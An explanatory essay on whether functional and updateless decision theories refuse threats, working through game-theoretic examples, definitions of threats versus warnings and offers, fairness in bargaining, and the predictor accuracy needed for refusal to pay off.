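# Do functional and updateless decision theories refuse threats, and what do exceptions to the refusal cost?

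## Threats, commitments and four decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose. Game theory extends it to situations where the outcome depends on the choices of several agents, who must each guess what the others will do. Both fields study threats. A threat is, roughly, an announcement that one agent will harm another under certain conditions. It is meant to change what the target does, and carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. Ransom demands, protection rackets and some kinds of military deterrence are examples. Economists and strategists have analysed such cases since the 1950s, mostly by asking which threats a sensible target should believe.

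A newer literature examines threats from the target's side. A threatener who can foresee that a target will never give in has nothing to gain from threatening it, so a target benefits from being known to refuse. Refusing is harder once a threat has arrived, because it then looks worse than giving in. Functional decision theory and updateless decision theory, two fairly recent theories of rational choice, are reputed to make agents refuse without an external commitment device. Whether they do depends on details of the theories and of the threatener, most of which a small numerical game can illustrate.

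### A threat as a game

The game has three steps. First, the threatener makes a threat or keeps quiet. If it makes a threat, the target gives in or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat or backs down. The threatener demands *d* = 10. If it carries out the threat, the target loses *h* = 100 and the threatener loses *c* = 30. These are units of utility, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 is exactly as bad as a sure loss of 10.

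| What happens | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target pays | *d* = 10 | −*d* = −10 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener carries it out | −*c* = −30 | −*h* = −100 |

The essay *Extortion and trade negotiations* uses the same tree and sets out the orderings of outcomes that make it extortion. Payment has to be the threatener's best outcome, and carrying out the threat has to leave the threatener worse off than backing down or never starting. For the target, paying and suffering the harm both have to be worse than no threat. The numbers above meet these conditions, as do those in another essay, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, where Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost to herself of $500 and asks him for $1,000. The cost of carrying out the threat is small relative to the demand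 in Alice's case and large in the table, but the next step requires only that *c* is above zero.

The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts at the last move and works towards the first. Suppose the target has refused. The threatener can carry out the threat and lose 30, or back down and lose nothing, so it backs down. The target can predict this, so it refuses and loses nothing instead of paying 10. The threatener can predict the refusal, so if making a threat takes any effort, it doesn't make one.

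The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best available from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The game also has a weaker kind of equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing plans alone. In it, the threatener plans to threaten and to punish refusal, and the target plans to pay. If the target switched to refusing, it would lose 100 instead of 10. The threatener has no reason to switch either, since it collects 10 and never has to carry out the punishment. This equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because punishing an actual refusal would leave the threatener worse off, so it would not do it. Economists say that such a threat is not credible.

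### How a threatener makes itself believed

People do give in to threats that would harm the threatener if carried out. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) pointed out that someone who makes such a threat has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after, but has a good incentive to bind himself to do so. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so the threatener wants to make it as certain as possible that he would carry it out if the target refused.

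In the running example, suppose the threatener can destroy its own option of backing down. This removes the third row of the table. The target now loses 100 by refusing and 10 by paying, so it pays, and the threatener gains 10 by having fewer choices. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". According to *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize organisation's summary of his work, Reinhard Selten later formalised Schelling's ideas about credible threats.

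A commitment here is a settled way of acting that an agent will follow even when it would then do better to depart from it. Schelling's threateners commit themselves by staking their reputation, signing contracts with third parties, or handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. A forfeit for backing down makes a threat credible if it exceeds *c*, the cost of carrying out the threat. For example, if carrying out the threat costs 30 but the threatener will owe somebody 40 if it backs down after a refusal, it does better to carry out the threat.

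Schelling also saw a weakness in this. Because the forfeit is a transfer, the threatener can bargain with the person who would receive it. Once the target has refused, the threatener can offer the holder of the forfeit 15 to cancel it. The holder gets 15 instead of nothing, the threatener loses 15 instead of 30, and the threatener does not carry out the threat. A target that expects this deal will refuse. The commitment therefore works only to the extent that the third party is unwilling or unable to renegotiate.

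Daniel Ellsberg started from the same observation in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). Threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off, and he listed four ways around this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the target unsure what would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational, possibly by being so. The last two change the target's beliefs but not the threatener's incentives. If the target thinks the threatener will follow through with probability *p*, it expects to lose 100*p* by refusing. It does better to pay whenever *p* is above *d*/*h*, which here is one in ten, so paying can be worthwhile even if the target thinks the threat is probably a bluff.

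The target can also protect itself with a commitment, provided that it commits first. Suppose it has irrevocably bound itself to refuse, and the threatener knows this. If the threatener makes the threat anyway, it gains nothing if it backs down and loses 30 if it has bound itself to punish. Schelling gives the example of police officers, who carry numbered tickets that nobody can erase. Once an officer has written down the licence number, the driver's threats can't change what he does, so he writes it before speaking to the driver. Bank vaults, another of Schelling's examples, have time locks for much the same reason. The target's commitment has to be in place and visible before the threatener commits, because a target that only starts refusing once a committed threat arrives will suffer the harm.

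### Four theories of choice

Schelling's targets need a lock, a rule or a printed form to commit themselves to refusing threats. They would not need these devices if their way of choosing already led them to refuse. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) claim that followers of the theory they propose resist extortion and don't need binding precommitments. Judging this claim requires understanding how the rival theories work.

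All the theories at issue tell an agent to maximise expected utility. The agent imagines, for each option *a*, how things would go, weights the utility of each possible outcome *o* by its probability in that imagined case, and takes the option with the highest total:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* would result if *a*) × U(*o*)

The disagreement is about the words "would result if".

An agent that follows **causal decision theory (CDT)** chooses the act with the best causal effects, given what it now knows. When it imagines an act, it changes only the act and what the act would cause. It holds everything else fixed, including any prediction already made about it. Formally, it maximises E[U | do(*a*), *x*], where U is utility, *x* is what the agent has observed, and do(*a*) marks an outside intervention that sets the act to *a*.

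**Evidential decision theory (EDT).** An EDT agent treats its own act as evidence about the world and chooses the act that would be the best news, which is the one that maximises E[U | *a*, *x*]. According to Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), EDT uses the agent's confidence in an outcome conditional on the act, while CDT uses its confidence that the outcome would come about if it performed the act. The two can differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

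**Functional decision theory (FDT).** An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. When it considers a different action, it assumes that another agent's accurate model of it would output that action too. It maximises E[U | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)]. The observation *x* is now the input to the procedure and no longer a fact that the agent conditions on.

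**Updateless decision theory (UDT).** A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best under its prior, the beliefs it held before making any observation. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every situation the agent might observe. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces it to two ideas: choose among policies instead of acts, and treat the choice as fixing the output of an algorithm and everything that follows logically from that output.

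FDT and UDT are closely related, and the boundary between them is unclear. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) note that neither has a full formal definition, which makes them hard to compare, though both seem meant to capture the same kinds of dependence. The FDT formula above selects one output for one observation. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version that selects a whole policy, and that the choice between versions makes a difference in certain dilemmas with several agents. That choice may therefore matter for threats, which involve at least two agents.

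A CDT target gives in to a threatener that has bound itself. Nothing the target does can make the threat go away, so it pays and loses 10 rather than refuse and lose 100. An EDT target also pays, because it has already seen the threat and refusing can no longer be evidence that no threat would come. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the CDT case with larger sums. A researcher who can predict the agent's behaviour from its source code plants a computer virus that will cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent wires over $100 million. The CDT agent wishes the virus were not there but pays because paying is now cheaper, and the researcher planted the virus only because he foresaw this.

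The case is awkward for CDT because the same agent would have chosen differently a little earlier. If it were designing another agent for that situation, it would design one that refuses. It would even pay to bind itself to refuse, as long as it could do so before the researcher got hold of its code. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a pure CDT agent may also be unable to commit to carrying out its own threats, in which case its targets can ignore them.

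### Acts, policies and the hitchhiker

Choosing an act differs from choosing a policy even when no one makes a threat. The usual example is a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares treat dying in the desert as equivalent to losing $1,000,000.

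At the cash machine, the agent is already safe, and paying would make it $1,000 poorer. A CDT agent does not pay because paying would cause only that loss, and an EDT agent does not pay because paying would be bad news. If these agents can foresee that they won't pay, they cannot honestly promise to, and the driver usually leaves them behind.

An agent choosing a policy weighs every outcome the policy could lead to. Suppose the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time, for payers and non-payers alike. An agent with a policy of paying loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and dies in the other, for an expected loss of $10,990. An agent with a policy of not paying dies in 99 cases and rides free in the other, for an expected loss of $990,000. FDT and UDT agents pay at the machine because paying is part of the better policy, even though they know they have already reached the city.

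Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for choosing this way. An agent that picks policies can always pick the one that responds to each observation as a CDT agent would, so it loses nothing by choosing among policies, whereas an agent that picks acts one at a time cannot always reproduce the best policy. But this argument compares the agents from the standpoint of someone who does not yet know how things turned out. The hitchhiker at the machine is $1,000 worse off for paying, and someone who thinks that only the remaining consequences should count will not be persuaded by an argument from averages.

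MacDermott and colleagues analyse a puzzle that Yudkowsky and Soares regard as exactly equivalent to the hitchhiker's. They find that a version of CDT also succeeds in it, provided that it chooses policies and does not first condition on what it has seen. The agent succeeds in this puzzle because it is updateless, and it does not need to treat its decision as the output of an algorithm.

The hitchhiker makes a promise and has to pay because the driver believed it. The lecture notes *Credible commitments* distinguish a threat, which burdens its maker if it fails to influence the other side, from a promise, which does so if it succeeds. The target of a threat chooses between the policies "pay if threatened" and "refuse if threatened". Comparing them requires counting the threats each policy would attract as well as the losses once a threat is made.

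### What a forecast depends on

The driver's decision to stop has to be connected to what the agent will do at the cash machine, although the agent's action comes later and cannot cause the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the connection with pocket calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other. They agree because they compute the same function, so if that function had a different value, both displays would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, because changing the colour of one would leave the other pink.

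A forecaster who predicts an agent's action by modelling how it decides is like the second calculator. If the model is rough, the prediction still depends on how the agent decides, but more weakly. By contrast, a threatener who picks targets by the size of their houses may often guess correctly who will pay, since rich people may tend to pay, but a particular target's way of deciding has no influence on whether he threatens them. A threatener is unresponsive if his threat does not depend on how the target would answer it, and a policy of refusing does not prevent such threats.

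Suppose a perfect forecaster threatens only those who will pay. A target who hears the threat can infer the forecast and refuse, which would make a perfect forecast false. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this sort of contradiction by letting a prediction depend on the agent's decision rule rather than on the single decision it ends up making. The threatener predicts whether the target would pay if threatened, and that question has an answer even if no threat is ever made. A consistent refuser would not pay, so a perfect forecaster does not threaten it and the contradiction does not arise.

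This kind of dependence also matters in cases where binding doesn't help. Meacham considers a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. Even a perfect binding device is useless to a CDT agent here, because nothing the agent does now can cause a different prediction. An FDT agent treats the earlier prediction as depending on the decision procedure it is now running, and chooses accordingly. Humans seldom meet predictors this good, but MacDermott and colleagues think AI systems might meet them often, because other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's code and weights.

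FDT's weakness is that nobody has a general method for telling which things depend on a decision procedure and which only correlate with it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what it needs to know. Whoever writes a worked example stipulates the dependence, so a verdict that an FDT agent refuses some threat rests on a stipulation about what the threatener's forecast depends on.

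### Chicken and the Ultimatum game

Two other games help to show where threats shade into other kinds of conflict. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each must swerve or go straight, without knowing what the other will do. In numbers that match the running example, with the row driver's payoff first:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
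| **Go straight** | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of the other, so the game has two stable outcomes, each favouring a different driver. In a third equilibrium, both randomise. Each goes straight one time in ten, which leaves the other indifferent between its options, and they crash once in a hundred games. A driver can break the symmetry by committing to go straight. Schelling describes a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop; if the other driver realises this, the other has to yield. Unlike the threatener and the target, the two drivers are in identical positions, so the same advice applies to both, and they crash if both follow advice to commit.

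In the Ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide 10 units between itself and a responder. They divide the units that way if the responder accepts, and both get 0 if it rejects. By backward induction, a responder that cares only about its own share accepts 1 unit rather than nothing, so if offers must be in whole units, the proposer offers 1 and keeps 9. Schelling said of final offers in general that they leave responsibility for the outcome with the other party, who can take the offer or leave it, and who takes it. But if the proposer knows that the responder's policy is to reject anything under 5, its best offer is 5. This policy resembles a target's refusal to pay a threatener, except that rejecting an offer leaves the responder where it started, at 0, while refusing to pay can leave the target at −100.

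Being known to refuse threats is an advantage in several of these games, but this alone doesn't show that FDT and UDT agents will refuse. Both theories recommend whatever policy does best against the threateners an agent expects to meet, and some of those may make their threats however the agent would respond. Even a target that does refuse threats might want to make an exception, such as one for threateners who have proved that they will carry out the threat whatever happens, since the target loses 10 by paying such a threatener and 100 by defying it. Would that exception give every other threatener a reason to acquire the same proof, and so undermine the refusal?

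## What counts as a threat

It is hard to discuss exceptions to refusing threats until it is clear what counts as a threat. A target that refuses threats also has to recognise them, and it can make two kinds of mistake. If it takes a real threat for ordinary bad news, it gives in, and other threateners learn that threatening it works. If it takes ordinary bad news for a threat, it refuses somebody who will do the harm even if it refuses, and loses 100 to save 10. For example, a homeowner who won't pay the mortgage because he sees foreclosure as a threat will lose the house.

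### Threats and warnings

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes warnings from threats. Suppose a speaker announces that he will do X unless the listener does Y. The announcement is a warning if doing X would be worse for the listener but not for the speaker, and a threat if it would be worse for both. In the running example, the distinction depends on *c*, the amount the speaker loses by doing the harm. At *c* = 30, the announcement is a threat. If the speaker lost nothing or gained 5, it would be a warning.

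Parfit's argument for ignoring threats depends on the distinction between threats and warnings. He imagines people who cannot deceive each other and who never do what they believe will be worse for them, except that some of them always fulfil their threats. Against these threat-fulfillers, he proposes becoming a "threat-ignorer", someone who ignores threats even when he knows this will be worse for him. A threat-fulfiller leaves a known threat-ignorer alone, because if he made a threat he would have to carry it out and would suffer for it. This works only if *c* is above zero. Someone who gains 5 by doing the harm has no reason to leave threat-ignorers alone, so the argument for refusing applies to threats but not to warnings.

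But whether carrying out a threat is "worse for the speaker" depends on the alternative, and a threatener can make the alternative worse. A threatener that has signed a contract to forfeit 40 for backing down does better to carry out the threat once the target has refused. If the target applied Parfit's definition at that moment, it would class the demand as a warning, and anyone could get round the rule by signing such a contract. This doesn't work if the target instead compares carrying out the threat with never having made it. The threatener gets −30 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the demand is still a threat.

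A reader proposes this comparison in the discussion of Mikhail Samin's essay *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. Samin agrees but adds that, for a statement to count as a warning, the speaker must not have acquired his reasons for doing the harm as a way of influencing people. Otherwise a blackmailer could train himself to enjoy cruelty and then truthfully say that he was only giving a warning. A statement is therefore a warning rather than a threat if the speaker would do the harmful thing anyway, for its own sake, even if neither the harm nor any preparation for it could influence you.

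One way to apply the test is to imagine that the message never arrives. Suppose a customer writes to a supplier that it will buy elsewhere unless the price falls by 5%. If a rival already charges 5% less, the customer will leave even if the supplier never reads the letter, and the supplier is better off reading it. If no such rival exists, the customer hopes it won't have to do what it said. The supplier would probably keep the customer if the letter were lost, so it risks losing the customer only because the customer hopes to lower the price.

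In another example that Samin and his readers discuss, a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that has worked loose from a hillside. On Samin's view, FDT and UDT agents would not swerve for a boulder that somebody had set rolling because they expected drivers to swerve, or for a person who had made himself as unresponsive as a boulder for the same reason. One reader points out that this gives threateners an incentive to disguise their threats as natural hazards. A disguised threat still counts as a threat by the test, but the driver can't tell it apart from a natural boulder.

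### Debts, taxes, prison and strikes

A lender that repossesses a house can sell it and recover some of its money. It would do this even if it had no hope of getting the borrower to pay, so announcing the repossession is a warning rather than a threat. Samin treats eviction the same way. His agents pay their rent because the landlord would otherwise let the flat to someone who does, as long as they are sure that nobody has merely made it look that way. These verdicts depend on the market. If the house would sell for 15,000 and the legal costs are 20,000, repossession loses the lender 5,000. A landlord in an emptying town may pay court fees and end up with a vacant flat. In these cases, the lender and the landlord would act only if they hoped to influence someone, so their announcements are threats.

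Prison for unpaid taxes is harder to classify. Seizing the money owed brings in revenue, so the state has a reason to do it even if it doesn't persuade anyone to pay. Jailing the taxpayer costs money and brings in none, so the state would have no fiscal reason to do it unless it got people to pay. Jailing therefore counts as a threat under the test. Samin calls taxes "somewhat threat-shaped" but doubts that they are unfair, since people generally want everyone to pay so that governments can work. That may be right, but the test doesn't depend on whether a demand is fair.

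*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) separates taxation from banditry on other grounds. In a state that works well, violence is predictable and avoidable, and comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn. Someone who pays his taxes knows that he won't get shot. Yudkowsky thinks most people care about this difference, though he grants that predictable laws can still be terribly unjust. He uses it to distinguish lawful from unlawful force, and it would make a poor test for threats. The violence in a well-run protection racket is also predictable and avoidable, since shopkeepers pay because it keeps their windows intact.

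Samin thinks it makes sense to imprison people to prevent them from committing more crimes, but argues that punishment that exists only to deter would not work on smarter agents. Suppose a court imposes ten years when six would be enough to protect the public. The state would want the six years even if no criminal ever responded to incentives, but the other four serve only to deter, so they are a threat. A reader objects that a smart individual should still take the whole sentence seriously, because the state will carry it out to deter everyone else. Samin replies that a society made up mostly of smart people would overthrow a government that did something unfair.

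The objection exposes a gap in the test of whether the harm could influence "you", which could mean one person or everyone who decides the same way. A lender might repossess a worthless house so that its next thousand borrowers keep paying. The harm will come whatever any one borrower does, as if it were a warning, but it is a threat to a thousand borrowers who all decide the same way, because the lender would give it up if they all refused. To tell whether it faced a warning or a threat, an FDT agent would have to work out how many of the others run something like its own decision procedure. A human taxpayer among millions who pay should assume that his refusal will change nothing.

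A strike announcement is a threat by Parfit's definition, because the strike loses the workers wages and the employer output, and the workers mean to come back as soon as the employer raises their pay. If they had better-paid jobs waiting and would leave anyway, they would be giving a warning. An employer that refused all threats would therefore never settle a strike, and a union with the same rule would never yield to a lockout, which looks like a bad rule for either of them. Most people would want to know whether the pay was fair before they said who was threatening whom. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of putting residents in danger, because they disagree about what each owed the other to begin with.

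### Offers and threats with the same payoffs

In 2010 Vladimir Nesov, an early contributor to work on updateless decision theory, asked whether blackmail is a concept of decision theory at all. People ordinarily compare a proposal with some default, roughly what would happen if the other party did nothing. Blackmail leaves you with two options that are both worse than the default, while trade leaves you with options that are better. But by the time you have to answer, the default is no longer available, and you can't tell from the payoffs of the two options which situation you are in. If any default were acceptable, a neighbour who refrains from blowing up your car would count as doing you a favour.

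In the running example, Ana owns a sluice gate upstream of Ben's farm. An open gate is worth 100 to Ben, who gets the water, and 30 to Ana, because the water turns a wheel on her land. She asks Ben for 10. The gate will be open if he pays and shut if he refuses.

| | Counting from an open gate: Ana, Ben | Counting from a shut gate: Ana, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben pays, gate open** | 10, −10 | 40, 90 |
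| **Ben refuses, gate shut** | −30, −100 | 0, 0 |

The right-hand column is the left-hand one with 30 added to each of Ana's payoffs and 100 to each of Ben's. Adding a constant to all of a player's utilities doesn't change which option is best, so the two columns are the same decision for a theory that maximises expected utility. Yet Ana is threatening to ruin Ben's crop at some loss to herself if the baseline is an open gate, whereas if the baseline is a shut gate, she is offering him 100 units of water for 10, and they both gain.

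Suppose the gate has been shut for years. Judged by custom, Ana is then making an offer. By the "would do it anyway" test, she is making a threat, because if she had no hope of getting money out of Ben, she would open the gate to run her wheel. The test is the better guide to when Ben should refuse, because if Ana knows that he will never pay, she opens the gate for her own sake and he gets the water free.

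Now take away the wheel and suppose that keeping the gate open costs Ana 3 in labour. Left to herself, she would shut it. If Ben never pays, he gets no water, even if the gate has long stood open. So Ben needs to know how Ana would act if he were certain not to pay. But that depends on facts she has good reason to hide, such as whether she has a wheel.

The test also differs from what most people mean by extortion. Suppose a stranger demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond. Under the test, his demand is a threat if he would otherwise have rescued the child for nothing, and an offer if he would otherwise have walked on. Most people would call it extortion in both cases, because they compare the demand with what the stranger ought to do. A parent deciding whether to pay needs to compare it with what he would otherwise do, because if he would have walked on, refusing means that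 the child drowns.

Nesov suspected that "blackmail" is how it feels when one's mind has already concluded, by a process it can't inspect, that it should not cooperate. If so, the advice to refuse blackmail is of little use without an account of how to identify it. One way to identify it without specifying a default outcome is to ask which proposals a policy would attract. Reliably paying for silence encourages people to dig up secrets, just as reliably paying for bread encourages people to bake. A target wants to attract bakers but would prefer that blackmailers pick somebody else. FDT and UDT agents could make this comparison without defining "threat", but they would need to know how other people's behaviour depends on their policy.

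### Is rejecting an unfair offer a threat?

In the Ultimatum game, a responder might reject anything below 5 units out of 10. If the proposer offers 4, rejecting it leaves the responder 4 units worse off and the proposer 6 worse off, so the policy is a threat by Parfit's definition. It is also a threat by the later test, because the responder would accept 4 if a machine picked the offers at random. Parfit gives a similar example, in which a threat-fulfiller whose help is indispensable says he will not cooperate unless he gets the largest share. The responder's demand for an equal share has the same form.

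The responder can make the same charge against the proposer. A proposer who insists on keeping 9, when he could have had 5, risks a loss to both of them in the hope that the responder will back down. An instruction to refuse threats does not determine how they should divide the 10 units. In the sluice gate case, there was at least a fact about what Ana would do if she had nothing to gain from Ben. Here, what the proposer would offer depends on what the responder would accept, which may in turn depend on what the proposer would offer.

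Refusing to pay a threatener can itself meet the definition of a threat. Suppose the target announces that it will refuse if anyone threatens it. The announcement is meant to change what the threatener does, and if the threatener has bound itself to punish, refusing leaves both worse off than paying would. Parfit calls such threats defensive, because they protect their maker from aggression. It is easy to tell defence from aggression in the running example, because a threatener who stays away from a refusing target keeps his 0, while a target who leaves others alone may still lose 10 or 100. It is much less clear who the aggressor is in the Ultimatum game, where neither player has anything at the start.

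Readers of Yudkowsky's fiction have argued about the same problem. The people of dath ilan, his invented society, learn never to give in to threats, and would sooner see aliens destroy the universe than pay them five dollars to leave it alone. They also learn to reject unfair splits just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by being unfair. Critics reply that this policy is also a threat, since a rejection hurts both players and is meant to get better offers.

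Rejecting 4 units in favour of nothing makes sense only if you expect it to change someone's behaviour, so it is still a threat even if, as one defence has it, the dath ilani word is narrower and covers only actions of that kind. A more promising defence is that a demand for 5, unlike a demand for 9, is for no more than well-coordinated rational players would get on average, and leaves the other player able to get as much. This clears the responder of making a threat, but only by bringing in a standard of fairness. Some readers have concluded that the definition included such a standard all along, and that in dath ilan a fair demand doesn't count as a threat whatever form it takes.

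That need not be circular if there is a way to settle what is fair first. The society uses the Shapley value, which pays each player the average of what it would add over all the orders in which the players could have joined. *Review: Planecrash*, an essay about the story in which dath ilan appears, claims that anyone who departs from this solution will do something obviously foolish in some situation. A reader's comment on the review disputes this, and the comment seems right. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets a particular set of conditions, but an agent can reject one of them without becoming incoherent. The commenter thinks that one condition, about the order of players in subgames, is rather artificial. Dropping it allows other rules, including the ROSE value, which its proponents describe as threat-resistant.

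Agents can disagree about what counts as a threat even in simple cases. Suppose two people do a job that pays 12 units and that neither could have done any of alone. One puts in effort worth 3 units and the other effort worth 1. The Shapley value divides the net gain of 8 equally, so they receive 7 and 5. Paying in proportion to effort gives them 9 and 3, and splitting the pay equally gives them 6 each. If the harder worker refuses to accept 6, she is enforcing a fair division by the first two standards but making a threat by the third. Two agents with different standards could each sincerely believe that they were refusing a threat.

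The argument for refusing threats depends on the definition of a threat more in some cases than in others. The definition hardly matters with a kidnapper who would lose by carrying out his threat and would have stayed at home if he had expected the family not to pay. Refusing him is the better policy whatever we call his demand. With taxes and strikes, the argument depends heavily on whose responses count and what each side was entitled to beforehand. In the Ultimatum game, it depends almost entirely on the definition, because nobody can apply "refuse threats" until someone has said what a fair offer is. People's confidence in the rule comes mostly from cases like the kidnapper's, and they shouldn't extend it to bargaining without a separate argument about fairness.

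## When functional and updateless agents refuse to pay

FDT and UDT agents have the clearest reason to refuse a threatener like the kidnapper who would have stayed at home if he had expected no ransom. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a numerical case of this kind, which they call mechanical blackmail. If the numbers or the blackmailer's knowledge are changed, the same theories can recommend paying.

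### Mechanical blackmail

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that would publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. When the program starts, it sends the agent a blackmail letter. She can't stop it after that, and the agent can stop it only by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts the agent perfectly, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the letter.

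In the running example's notation, *d* is 1,000, and *h* and *c* are both 1,000,000. The program works like one of Schelling's commitment devices, because the blackmailer can't back down once she has started it.

After the letter arrives, CDT and EDT agents both take the running program as given and pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can work this out beforehand, so she starts the program.

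An FDT agent refuses to pay because it considers what its decision procedure outputs when the input is "letter received". That output determines both the agent's response to the letter and the blackmailer's prediction. If the output is "pay", she predicts payment and starts the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", she predicts a refusal and leaves the program alone, so no letter arrives and the agent loses nothing.

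This reasoning is strange because the agent, holding the letter, evaluates refusing by imagining a world with no letter. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review by a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, objects that FDT here values an act by looking only at scenarios in which nobody performs it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the description. Their agent does respond to the letter, by asking what its procedure should output for the input "letter" instead of "no letter". They add that a CDT agent also imagines something impossible when it considers an act the blackmailer did not predict, because it imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake.

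If the prediction is perfect, an agent that refuses never sees the letter. But a blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes will send letters to some agents that refuse, and they have to decide whether to pay. Some readers overlook these agents when they conclude from the perfect case that it makes no sense to ask whether the agent should pay, only what kind of agent it is.

### Choosing the policy first

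The computer virus case from Soares and Fallenstein, which they call counterfactual blackmail, has the same structure, with a demand of $100 million and a harm of at least $150 million to each side. They conclude that the agent should refuse by comparing policies. The researcher predicts the agent's policy and deploys the virus only if that policy is to pay, in which case the agent loses $100 million. Refusing is the better policy, so an agent that observes the virus follows that policy and refuses.

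This agent compares the policies without first taking the virus as given, so it doesn't need to imagine that the virus is absent. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that it acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was only part of the researcher's prediction of how it would respond to one. If it is part of the prediction, refusing keeps the researcher from using the virus.

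An agent that considers only causal effects can also refuse here if it chooses a policy without first conditioning on the virus. Soares and Fallenstein show the limits of this with a variant they call retro blackmail, in which the researcher has the agent's original source code. After he gets the code, but before he decides whether to deploy the virus, the agent can modify itself so that it will refuse. He knows this and has to predict from the original code whether the agent will do it.

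The agent would do best to be the kind that modifies itself to refuse, since the researcher would foresee this and leave it alone. But a CDT agent treats the copy of itself that the researcher is studying as causally separate. If it expects the copy to decline the modification, it expects the virus to come whatever it does now. Modifying itself would then mean losing $150 million instead of paying $100 million, so it declines, and might pay up to $49 million to avoid the modification. Choosing among policies doesn't help if the agent still considers only causal effects. A UDT agent treats its choice as also determining what the copy does, so it modifies itself to refuse. The researcher predicts this and does not deploy the virus.

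### How accurate the forecast has to be

These verdicts assume that the threatener forecasts how this particular target would respond, makes the threat only if it expects payment, and forecasts accurately. In practice no forecast is perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009. An agent that pays will always get the blackmail letter and lose $1,000. An agent that refuses gets the letter only when the blackmailer makes a mistake, and then loses $1,000,000, for an average loss of $900. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even when it holds a letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

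They also write that the agent would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. This looks like a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average, while paying costs $1,000. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100 on average. The two policies cost the same at 0.1%.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not state a general condition, but it is easy to derive one. Suppose a target that would pay receives a threat with probability *t*, and one that would refuse receives a threat with probability *e*. Suppose also that the threatener always carries out a threat that the target refuses. Then paying costs *t* × *d* on average and refusing costs *e* × *h*, so refusing is the better policy when

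*e* × *h* < *t* × *d*

or, equivalently, when *e*/*t* is less than *d*/*h*. In the running example, *d*/*h* is one in ten. Refusing is better only if a target that refuses attracts fewer than a tenth of the threats that a target that pays would attract.

Now suppose the threatener's forecast is right with probability *q* for both kinds of target, and that it threatens whenever it forecasts payment. Then *t* = *q* and *e* = 1 − *q*. The condition becomes (1 − *q*) × *h* < *q* × *d*, which simplifies to

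*q* > *h*/(*h* + *d*)

The table applies this formula to the running example, the two blackmail cases, and a demand for $1 backed by a threat of $1,000,000 in harm.

| Case | Demand *d* | Harm *h* | Accuracy above which refusing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10 | 100 | 90.9% |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 60% |
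| One-dollar demand | $1 | $1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

How accurate the threatener must be for refusing to be the better policy varies widely. The researcher with the virus needs to do only somewhat better than a coin toss, because he asks for two thirds of what the agent stands to lose. The mechanical blackmailer has to be almost perfect. If she were right 99% of the time, like the driver in the hitchhiker puzzle, an agent that paid would lose $990 on average and one that refused would lose $10,000, so an FDT agent would pay her.

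The last row is based on an example from *On Functional Decision Theory*, in which somebody can escape ruin by paying $1 to an extremely reliable but not infallible blackmailer. According to the paper, FDT recommends refusing. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, this is true only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million. Against a blackmailer who is right 99.99% of the time, paying costs about $1 on average and refusing costs $100, so an FDT agent pays. Whether it would be sensible to refuse a better predictor after the letter has arrived is a separate dispute.

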